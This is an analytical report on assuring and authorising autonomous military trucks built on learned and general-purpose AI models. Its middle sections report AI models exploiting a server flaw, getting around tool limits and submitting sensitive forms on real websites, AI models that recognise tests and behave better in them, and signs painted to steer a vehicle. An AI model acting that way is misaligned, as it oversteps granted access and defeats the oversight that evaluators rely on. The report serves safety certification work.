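Suppose the army replaces the truck's learned driver with a vision-language-action model. The old driver's training data contained no mattresses, and the new model's probably contains thousands. A mattress in the lane is still novel because nobody has tested the truck with one. Broad training therefore does not change q, the novelty rate in the risk budget, but it may reduce f, the chance that the truck fails when it does not detect the novelty and keeps driving.

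Some of the best evidence for this comes from robot arms. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls several kinds of robot. The model often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. In one test, it successfully folded T-shirts in 80 per cent of attempts with a heavy two-armed robot on which the company had collected no laundry data. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. Varied training data seems to be part of the reason. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on unseen tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

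*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from university researchers, reports worse results for 12 vision-language-action models tested on matched sets of familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The models averaged 32.9 per cent on the familiar tasks and 7.2 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. Nine of the 12 scored zero on the unfamiliar tasks that tested the ability to combine skills. One model with a reported success rate of 99.1 per cent on an older benchmark scored 8.0 per cent overall. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of kinds of disturbance rose from one to three.

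These results conflict less than they seem to. The models also did badly on Xiao and colleagues' familiar tasks, so the benchmark is hard in general. Extra training aimed at one model's weaknesses raised its score on held-out scenarios by 72.4 points. Physical Intelligence chose its own unseen tasks, so DARPA's objection to developers inventing their own novelties applies. An evaluator should probably treat 60 to 80 per cent as what a good model can score on tests its developer designed, and expect a lower score on an independent test set.

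There is less comparable evidence for vehicles. Waymo's record in Atlanta reflects the performance of a complete system, so it doesn't show how much a general-purpose model would contribute.

The robot figures give a rough idea of how much broad training might help the truck. If the truck failed in 20 to 40 per cent of untested conditions, rather than the 50 per cent assumed earlier, the detection rate it needs at a novelty rate of one in 1,000 would fall from 85.7 per cent to between 63 and 82 per cent. It would still have to recognise most novel conditions. The comparison is loose, because a robot that drops a T-shirt fails at its task without endangering anyone.

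### Training data that nobody can inspect

An evaluator who wants to test a system on objects absent from its training data has to search the data first. Viewing a billion pictures at one per second would take about 32 years, and the supplier may not allow access at all. Even developers can't be sure what their own data contain. Ai and colleagues concede that they could not definitively tell which test tasks were unseen, because related skills might appear in the data under another label or as part of another task.

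This makes part of the depot truck's requirement untestable, since it specifies obstacles "of a type absent from the training data". The army could replace that phrase with "absent from the data used to adapt the model and from the developer's test records", both of which are small enough to check. But the new wording is easier to satisfy, because an object can count as novel even if the model learned about it in its general training. To make the test harder, the evaluator could add objects that did not exist when training ended, such as odd shapes welded from scrap.

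For the same reason, "out-of-distribution" no longer has a clear reference point. The detectors described earlier compare an input with the training data, and almost any picture resembles something in a collection of billions. Developers could instead store the features of the truck's 10,000 trial encounters and raise an alarm when a new encounter is far from all of them. This comes closer to showing a certifier whether any evidence covers the current situation. It would probably also raise more alarms, because the trial log is much narrower than the training data.

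### An operating domain that includes language

The operating domain is harder to state because instructions become part of it. The original truck followed a route from a dispatcher, but the new one might receive an instruction such as "Take this round the back, but keep away from the clinic". The domain table does not list the sentences a dispatcher could type.

Unusual instructions are a kind of novelty. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to do the opposite of what they had always done in training, such as putting the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish. Earlier models struggled, and the new model did much better. An autonomous truck with the earlier models' weakness might drive its usual route even when the dispatcher orders a detour around a minefield.

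An enemy could also use language to manipulate the system. A model that reads signs may treat words painted on a wall as an order, so a red team should test for this.

The army can narrow the domain here, as it would for weather, by having the truck accept only a dozen fixed commands with a few settings each, which testers can cover. The army loses some of the flexibility that made the general-purpose model attractive, but the truck keeps any improvement in recognising objects.

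### Right once and right every time

Most published scores for general-purpose models measure whether a model can do a task, but certifiers need to know whether it will do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had four similar versions. The researchers put every version to each model six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times in a row.

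The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers to a question had to be correct, the average was 86 per cent. Models with similar scores on a single try can differ more on this stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

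The lower figure matters more for an operational role because the system repeats the same task many times. The guard at the depot gate sees 500 missions a year. If each mission depended on one judgement of this kind, and the truck got 2.2 per cent of them wrong, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on a single try, there would be 11 wrong judgements a year. The target of one failure in 10,000 missions allows one failure in 20 years. This comparison exaggerates the risk, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development, and not every wrong judgement causes an accident. It still shows that a score in the high nineties falls far short of a safety target.

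The pattern of errors also matters. A model that was right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try and got at least one of four tries right 97.9 per cent of the time, so nearly all its errors were repeatable. A tester can find a repeatable error with a single trial of the right condition, but the developer can't remove it by running the model several times and taking a vote.

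Adding a second company's model as a monitor may help less than expected, because different models tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one set of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version.

Vision was the weakest area, which is a concern for vehicles and weapons. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its score on the strict measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the models answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. A car that treats a road worker's stop sign like a fixed one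 makes a similar mistake.

Human raters also made mistakes on these questions. They got 90.8 per cent of the original versions right, less than the best models, though nobody measured how consistent the raters were across repeats. Their strengths differed from the models'. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning. This gives some support for having a person check the system's interpretation of visual input, provided the person has time to do so.

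Before the study's main tests, Google retired one of the models and redirected requests for it to a newer one. This matters for certification, because if the truck used a model over a network, the provider could suddenly replace it with one the army hadn't tested. The contract should fix the version, and the army should preferably hold its own copy. The contract should also fix the amount of reasoning, because a moving truck leaves little time for it, and three of the leading models lost 18 to 20 points on the strict measure at low effort.

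### Unintended actions

A general-purpose model that can use software can fail in more ways than a detector that might miss a mattress. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. It exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

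In several of these cases, the model got around a restriction that blocked its goal. Conventional hazard analysis assumes that a component uses only the channels in the design. But a language model on a supply truck with a delivery deadline and a network connection might request a gate code it isn't authorized to use. Analysts should therefore list everything the model can reach, not just what they expect it to use. Removing the connection is stronger protection than telling the model to stay within its limits.

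*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but also makes the tests less like real use.

### When a model recognises a test

All the statistical limits on failure assume that the system behaves in a trial as it would in service. This assumption may not hold if the model can recognise a trial, because it might then behave better in it, whether or not anyone trained it to do so.

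Suppose the truck passes 2,995 trials without a failure, which normally supports a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. If the model recognised 99 per cent of the trials as tests and behaved more safely in them than it would in service, only about 30 were informative, and they show only that the truck's failure rate in service is below about 10 per cent. The evaluator can't make this correction in practice, because a model may recognise a test without any sign of it in its output.

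Physical tests contain many clues that they are tests, such as a foam boulder, an empty range or a safety driver in the cab, all visible to a camera. The evaluator could mix recordings of trials with recordings of ordinary missions and check whether the model, or another one, can tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, there is less reason to worry that the model recognizes tests. If it does better, the evaluator can remove the clues one at a time. The evaluator could also compare the rate of minor errors in trials with the rate in the first months of service, but only after the decision to deploy.

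Mistaking a real situation for an exercise is also dangerous, because a model may then do things it would otherwise avoid. In its assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. A model's stated view of its situation may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour. The case is narrow, since the exercise had instructed the model to attack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The company also found that the model never tried to hide its actions. A certifier would need to know how often models behave well in tests and worse in service, which these findings do not establish.

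### Which rules apply

Rules for a whole vehicle or weapon generally reach systems built on general-purpose models. Rules for the AI component often leave them out.

| Rule | Does it reach these systems? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if the system is an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon | Writing design requirements for open-ended behaviour |
| Manual 5000.101 | Not generative AI or reinforcement learning | The programme has to devise its own method |
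| ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the UN regulation | Yes, for road vehicles within their scope | Arguing about gaps in data that nobody can inspect |
| EASA's proposal and ARP6983/ED-324 | At most, fixed models in limited roles | Showing that the data are complete and representative |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for the high-risk uses it covers | Stating one accuracy figure for many tasks |

Vision-language-action models are hard to classify under the military manual's categories. They mostly learn from recorded demonstrations, which resembles the supervised learning that the manual covers. But Physical Intelligence's model is built on a vision-language model, uses generated images as short-term goals, and learns partly from recorded attempts by robots that used reinforcement learning. Two programme offices could therefore classify the same model differently. If an office classified it as generative,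 the directive would still require testing of an armed system that used it, but the testers would have no prescribed method.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier may keep its model out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that draws on the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and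 an order to remove Anthropic's products followed.

Anthropic holds that frontier models are not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though it does not object to military use in general. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* summarises the company's view this way: Claude could help America fight its wars but could not kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded that the law, not the supplier, set the limits on use.

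The two positions partly address different questions, because accepting "any lawful use" would not have put Claude in charge of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 would still have required testing and, for some weapons, senior review. A military can reasonably want accountable officials to make those decisions, especially since a contractual ban also prohibits easy cases, such as shooting down small drones over empty desert. But this argument relies on the department's own checks, which set no numerical threshold and include little guidance on testing generative AI. A supplier that has seen its model fail has some reason to want its own limit until those checks improve.

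The available evidence on reliability supports Anthropic's position, at least for weapons that must pick out targets among civilians. Its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, and 62 per cent on the vision questions. Targeting is a different task from counting mugs, and a weapon maker would add other sensors and adapt the model, but someone would still have to show that these changes close the gap.

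The courts have instead been deciding whether the government had the power to exclude the company. On 27 August, a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Pentagon declined to comment (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed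 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

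## Building the assurance case and deciding whether to authorise

An official must eventually decide whether the depot truck may run without a driver, whatever software it uses. The usual way to organise the evidence is an assurance case, which breaks one claim about the truck into smaller claims until a test result, a calculation or a design document can support each one. Whoever writes the case must therefore explain how, for example, a trial with 20 strange objects bears on the risk to the guard at the gate.

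### A case for conditions nobody foresaw

Whether the case covers novelty depends on how its top claim is worded. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard claim for American military AI: the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". A truck could meet that claim and still behave very badly outside its operating domain.

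The University of York's SACE method requires more. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its stated operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. To support the second part, the developer has to show that the truck recognises when it is leaving its domain, follows a strategy that minimises risk once outside, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions.

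That covers a truck caught by snow on a road approved for dry weather, but not a truck that meets a mattress on the same road in sunshine, because the second truck is still inside its domain. For the mattress, the York pattern relies on the developer's list of hazardous scenarios being complete. Osborne and Hawkins explain in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that without a human to handle the unexpected, developers need more confidence that they understand every hazardous scenario in advance. But nobody can show that such a list is complete, so a case for the truck should also include claims about how often it will meet hazardous scenarios that aren't on the list, and what it will do when that happens.

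Suppose the top claim is that the truck fails in no more than one in 10,000 missions on the fenced road in dry daylight, including missions where it encounters conditions nobody foresaw. With the figures from the risk budget, the part of the case that deals with novelty might look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one mission in 1,000 meets a novel condition | Trial log and estimate of unseen types; inspections of the fence | The log covers one summer |
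| The truck recognises at least 90 per cent of novel conditions in time | Blind trials with unfamiliar objects | Future surprises may not resemble the testers' objects |
| The truck notices when it leaves its domain | Trials at the edges of the domain | It has no sensor for ice |
| The fallback fails at most once in 100 uses | Repeated emergency stops | Every stop was on clean tarmac |
| At most one mission in 500 has a false alarm | Logs of ordinary missions | A repaired camera may produce more |
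| Control passes safely between the truck and people | Timed, unannounced takeovers | Operators knew they were in a trial |

For the third row, Hawkins and colleagues give a useful test plan. The truck can approach the boundary from inside, cross it, approach it from outside or re-enter. In each case it can react at the wrong time, misjudge which side it is on, or keep its last judgement for too long or too short a time. That makes 12 kinds of failure to look for. Developers may also have to measure a condition indirectly, for example by using the speed of automatic windscreen wipers to detect heavy rain. This works while rain is falling, but the wipers stop before the road dries.

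The last row is harder to satisfy than it looks. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can take around 35 seconds to regain stable steering control of an autonomous car. At 40 km/h the truck would travel about 390 metres in that time, which is another reason for it to stop before handing over control. An operator who misunderstands a sensible stop may also override it and make the situation worse.

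For the learned obstacle detector, the developer can use York's companion method, AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument. Verification must be independent of development, and the people who choose the verification data should try to make the model fail. In an example with a road sign detector, performance falls below the requirement once simulated fog passes a certain density. The developer can then argue that ordinary fog stays below that density, or exclude denser fog from the operating domain.

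AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. If the army used a general-purpose model instead, it could not carry out much of the data stage, because nobody could inspect most of the training data.

### How a doubt defeats the case

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that would make a claim false or leave it unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby make defeaters central to their approach, Assurance 2.0. They want the argument to rest on established theories and to be examined dialectically, with people arguing both for and against it. They aim for an indefeasible case, in which no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

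The truck's case has little margin. If every figure is exactly at its limit, the truck fails 9.9 times in 100,000 missions, and the target allows 10. Suppose a reviewer points out that all the emergency stops took place on clean tarmac. The army repeats them with spilled diesel on the road and finds that the fallback fails once in 50 uses. The total rises to 12.8 failures in 100,000 missions, which defeats the top claim even though the novelty detector works as promised. The army must then revise the case, and it can improve the brakes, lower the speed limit or keep fuel tankers off the road.

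Small doubts about individual sub-claims also add up. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the six, and the errors are independent, the assessor can be only 74 per cent confident that all six are true. To be 95 per cent confident in all six, the assessor needs about 99 per cent confidence in each. The trial of unfamiliar objects would then require 44 successes in a row, up from 29. The Department of Defense guidebook lists this kind of confidence calculation among the difficulties of the method, and in practice many of the percentages would be judgements.

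Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for the underlying causes of uncertainty in such arguments. They think a combination of extensions to conventional methods may partly close the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems. Looking for causes is useful for the truck because different causes need different remedies. More trials reduce the uncertainty from having tested only 29 objects, but not the uncertainty about whether those objects resemble what will turn up next winter. Reducing that takes better knowledge of the road or a narrower domain. A single confidence figure for the whole case would not show which remedy is needed.

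### The problem of confirmation bias

An engineer whose job is to show that a truck is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases in general for this reason and would rather engineers try to show that a system is unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft supports her view. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. An independent adviser had endorsed their work without checking it properly.

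Defenders of assurance cases reply that the case should include the counter-arguments. The guidebook recommends recording potential defeaters with the response to each. This lets an official see that someone asked about diesel on the road and what the tests found. But authors can fill the list with doubts they already know how to answer, so the official should be suspicious of a list with no unresolved doubts.

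The other reply is independent assessment. The Nimrod case shows that independence is of little use without time, access and a willingness to object. One way to check how thorough the assessors are is to plant mistakes. Suppose the army secretly puts ten into the draft case, to be removed afterwards, and the assessors find seven of them along with 14 genuine ones. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft had about 20 genuine mistakes and the assessors missed about six. Genuine mistakes are probably harder to find, so six is likely to be an underestimate.

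Together, assessors also need to cover the whole system. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only mechanical reliability. Both could approve a robot that moves dangerously when someone puts a misleading patch in front of its camera.

None of this fully answers Leveson's objection, because an adversarial review finds only the doubts that its reviewers can think of, and the claim concerns conditions that nobody anticipated. This is a good reason to limit what the first authorisation allows.

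### Authorising one task at a time

The Department of Defense guidebook describes task-based certification, in which an autonomous system, somewhat like a trainee, is certified for limited operations and specific tasks, then for more as it proves itself. The army might certify the truck to carry stores along the fenced road by day, but not to reverse into a loading bay or cross the public road. The guidebook warns that realistic scenarios and suitable measures take time to develop.

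The approach can miss combinations of tasks and conditions. A truck with one certificate for towing a trailer and another for driving in rain has not necessarily shown that it can tow in rain. Each certificate should therefore list the conditions it covers as well as the task.

For the first task, the army could withdraw supervision in steps.

| Step | Supervision | People near the road | Condition for the next step |
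|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety driver in the cab | None | 3,000 missions without a failure |
| 2 | One remote operator per truck | None | 30,000 missions in total without a failure |
| 3 | One remote operator per five trucks | Guard at the gate | Indicators stay within their limits for a year |
| 4 | As in step 1 | As in step 1 | A new task or domain, with its own conditions |

The numbers come from the formula for failure-free tests. After 3,000 missions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If the guard returned to the gate for the next 27,000 missions, up to 27 of them might fail. At one death in 50 failures, that is about half an expected death, so the guard should stay away until the record supports a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000. After n missions without a failure, the next m missions could contain up to about 3m/n failures. A fleet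 that grows tenfold at each step therefore carries ten times as much risk as one that repeats the same number of missions.

Step 1 only works if the army counts every rescue by the safety driver as a failure, unless a replay shows that the truck would have stopped anyway. Otherwise the record shows how the truck performs with a safety driver, whom the army is about to remove.

With ten trucks each making 20 missions a day, 30,000 missions take 150 days, and the software is supposed to stay the same throughout. Developers will want to fix problems sooner. The guidebook describes performance growth curves, which plot failures over time as engineers correct them and then extrapolate the trend, but it warns that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. The curves are reasonable for planning when the truck might be ready, but a forecast improvement shouldn't count towards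 the 30,000 missions.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has the best-documented staged build-up. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people would report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. Waymo says it had driven more than 220 million such miles by March 2026, and it had reached 271.3 million by June. It drove 92 million of these in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and almost 9 million in Atlanta.

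| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Each increase in Waymo's mileage made a more serious kind of crash measurable. Human drivers have only about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so the first million miles provided almost no evidence about crashes this serious. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower than the human rate. Waymo still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

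The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Crashes are counted regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which someone else drove into the back of a Waymo car.

The human figures are adjusted for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. It doesn't do this for the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

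The comparison is weak evidence about the next software release, because the figures pool all releases. Suppose an update made crashes with serious injuries ten times as common. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, there would still be roughly a two-in-three chance of no such crash in the first week. Waymo treats the fleet data as a check after deployment. It decides whether a release is ready by testing it against acceptance criteria, and supports that process with a safety case. An official who watches only the crash rate can also miss a specific weakness, such as the one behind Waymo's 2025 recall.

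Delay can also cause harm. When its cars had driven 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, withdrawing the fleet for a year of further tests would have led to about 45 more such crashes. This argument depends on the service's record, so it was much weaker at one million miles, when nobody could have known how many crashes the cars were preventing.

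### When a war does not allow a build-up

Waymo could start on quiet streets and wait for the data to accumulate, but an army at war may be unable to do either. Few supply routes at the front are easy, jamming can cut off the remote operator, and a safety driver in the cab would be exposed to the danger the truck was meant to spare them. The enemy may change tactics several times in the 150 days it takes to complete 30,000 missions. A lost truck may also leave no record of whether a software failure or enemy fire destroyed it.

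The commander may need far fewer than 30,000 missions, however. Suppose one trip in 2,000 kills a human driver. If an uncrewed truck fails on one mission in 100, and one failure in 50 kills a bystander, it causes one death in 5,000 missions. About 300 missions without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 100, and ten trucks could complete them in two days. Refusing to use the truck until it met the peacetime standard would probably lead to more deaths.

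But this shifts risk from the soldiers who would have driven to whoever is beside the road. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not those who bear it, and want developers to record the basis for accepting it. If the bystanders are civilians who had no say, the commander should look for routes away from them before accepting this shift in risk. Also, 300 missions provide only weak evidence about rare events.

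An urgent authorisation should therefore name the route, the number of trucks and an expiry date. The expiry date matters most, because an emergency measure that seems to work tends to become permanent. When the authorisation expires, the army can renew it using the evidence gathered in the meantime, or complete the missing steps.

### Keeping the authorisation valid

For Kapusta and colleagues, declaring a system assured depends on continuing work to keep the declaration true, with new checks at intervals or after particular events. For the truck, the simplest way to organise that work is to attach a safety performance indicator to each numerical claim in the case. The indicator is a measurement with a limit, chosen so that crossing the limit casts doubt on the claim.

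| Claim | What to count over 5,000 missions | Expected at the limit of the claim | Suspend and review at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mission in 1,000 meets novelty | Surprises, including harmless ones | 5 | 10 |
| The truck recognises 90 per cent of novelty | Objects that the scanner caught and the novelty detector missed | Fewer than 1 | 3 |
| One mission in 500 has a false alarm | Unnecessary stops | 10 | 17 |
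| The fallback fails once in 100 uses | Stops that ended in a collision or off the road | Fewer than 1 | 2 |

Ten trucks complete 5,000 missions in 25 days. If the claims are true, each limit causes a needless suspension in at most about 3 per cent of these periods. If part of the fence comes down and the novelty rate rises to one in 300, the surprise count has a 97 per cent chance of reaching ten within 5,000 missions. The other counts are less sensitive because the events they record are rare. A single failed stop should therefore lead to an investigation even though it doesn't reach the limit.

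A surprise count misses any novelty the truck fails to recognise. Reviewing random recordings would take a long time to find something that happens once in 10,000 missions, so the army can instead look for disagreements between two independent parts of the truck. Someone should watch the recording whenever the laser scanner triggers an emergency stop and the camera's novelty detector has flagged nothing. This misses cases in which both failed harmlessly, so depot staff also need an easy way to report odd behaviour.

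The threshold for reporting incidents should be low, because minor incidents happen long before serious ones and may have the same cause. American rules require Waymo to report even minor crashes, and in 41 per cent of those it reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Reports also need the right details, such as location, without which it is hard to see that several crashes happened at the same junction. The American form stopped asking for postcodes in mid-2025 and restored the field that September.

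Counts alone won't show whether the assurance case still makes the right claims. Paterson and colleagues separate online monitoring, which checks a model against its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements still fit the work. They describe an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. In clinical use, it sometimes identified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included that possibility, and a monitor that scored only the diagnosis would have recorded a success.

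The guidebook also recommends testing after fielding, including red-team attacks and regular exercises in realistic conditions. It acknowledges that this requires staff and can disrupt operations. A depot could reserve one truck each month for this testing.

Regardless of what the indicators show, some events should lead to retesting: a new sensor, a new route or season, a change in the people nearby, evidence of enemy interference, or a surprise of a kind missing from the hazard analysis. The official should list these events in the authorisation, with the test each one requires, because after an incident everyone will be under pressure to decide that it doesn't require retesting.

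Software updates are the most frequent trigger. The guidebook suggests code isolation, which means keeping critical software separate from the rest so that a change to one part can't affect the other. A new screen layout for the dispatcher then needs only a short test, but a change to the braking software needs a full one. Retraining the learned driver can't count as a minor change under this scheme, even if it changes few lines of code.

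Even an unchanged model may need retesting if the computer it runs on changes. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector whose developers compress its weights to run on a small onboard computer, which can make it less accurate. They repeat the verification tests on the final hardware. The army should do the same and install each update on one or two trucks first, with the previous version ready to restore.

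### A checklist for the approving official

The truck is unarmed, so the senior reviews of Directive 3000.09 don't apply, and the decision falls to whoever has the authority to accept the truck's residual risk. That official should set the thresholds before seeing the results. The official can also refuse only part of the proposed use, since an assurance case that fails for the open road may be good enough for the fenced one.

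Some proposals should be rejected whatever their test results. The University of York (2022) argues against using systems with evolving goals for safety-related tasks in open and changing surroundings, because nobody can yet give enough assurance that the goals will stay appropriate. It also supports machine learning only for specific tasks in a well-defined context, which would exclude a single learned model that handles everything from camera input to steering. A strong independent guard might justify an exception for such a model, but hardly for a system with evolving goals.

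| Question | Refuse, or restrict the authorisation, if |
|---|---|
| Does the top claim cover conditions that nobody foresaw? | It applies only to listed scenarios |
| Who could be hurt, and do they know? | The case leaves out a group of people near the route |
| Where does the novelty rate come from? | It has no data behind it, or the data come from another route or season |
| Did people outside the development team choose the unfamiliar test conditions? | The developer chose or saw them |
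| Does the fallback work when the main sensor fails? | Both depend on the same sensor, or no safe state exists on part of the route |
| Which doubts remain open? | There are none on record, or one of them would push the risk over the target |
| Did the assessors have the time, access and freedom to object? | They relied on the developer's summaries |
| What is the smallest useful first step? | The proposal starts with the whole fleet or with no supervision |
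| Which results would suspend the authorisation? | Nobody has set limits, or nobody has the power to stop the trucks |
| Does the evidence describe this version of the software? | The developer can update the driving software without approval |
| When does the authorisation expire? | It has no date |
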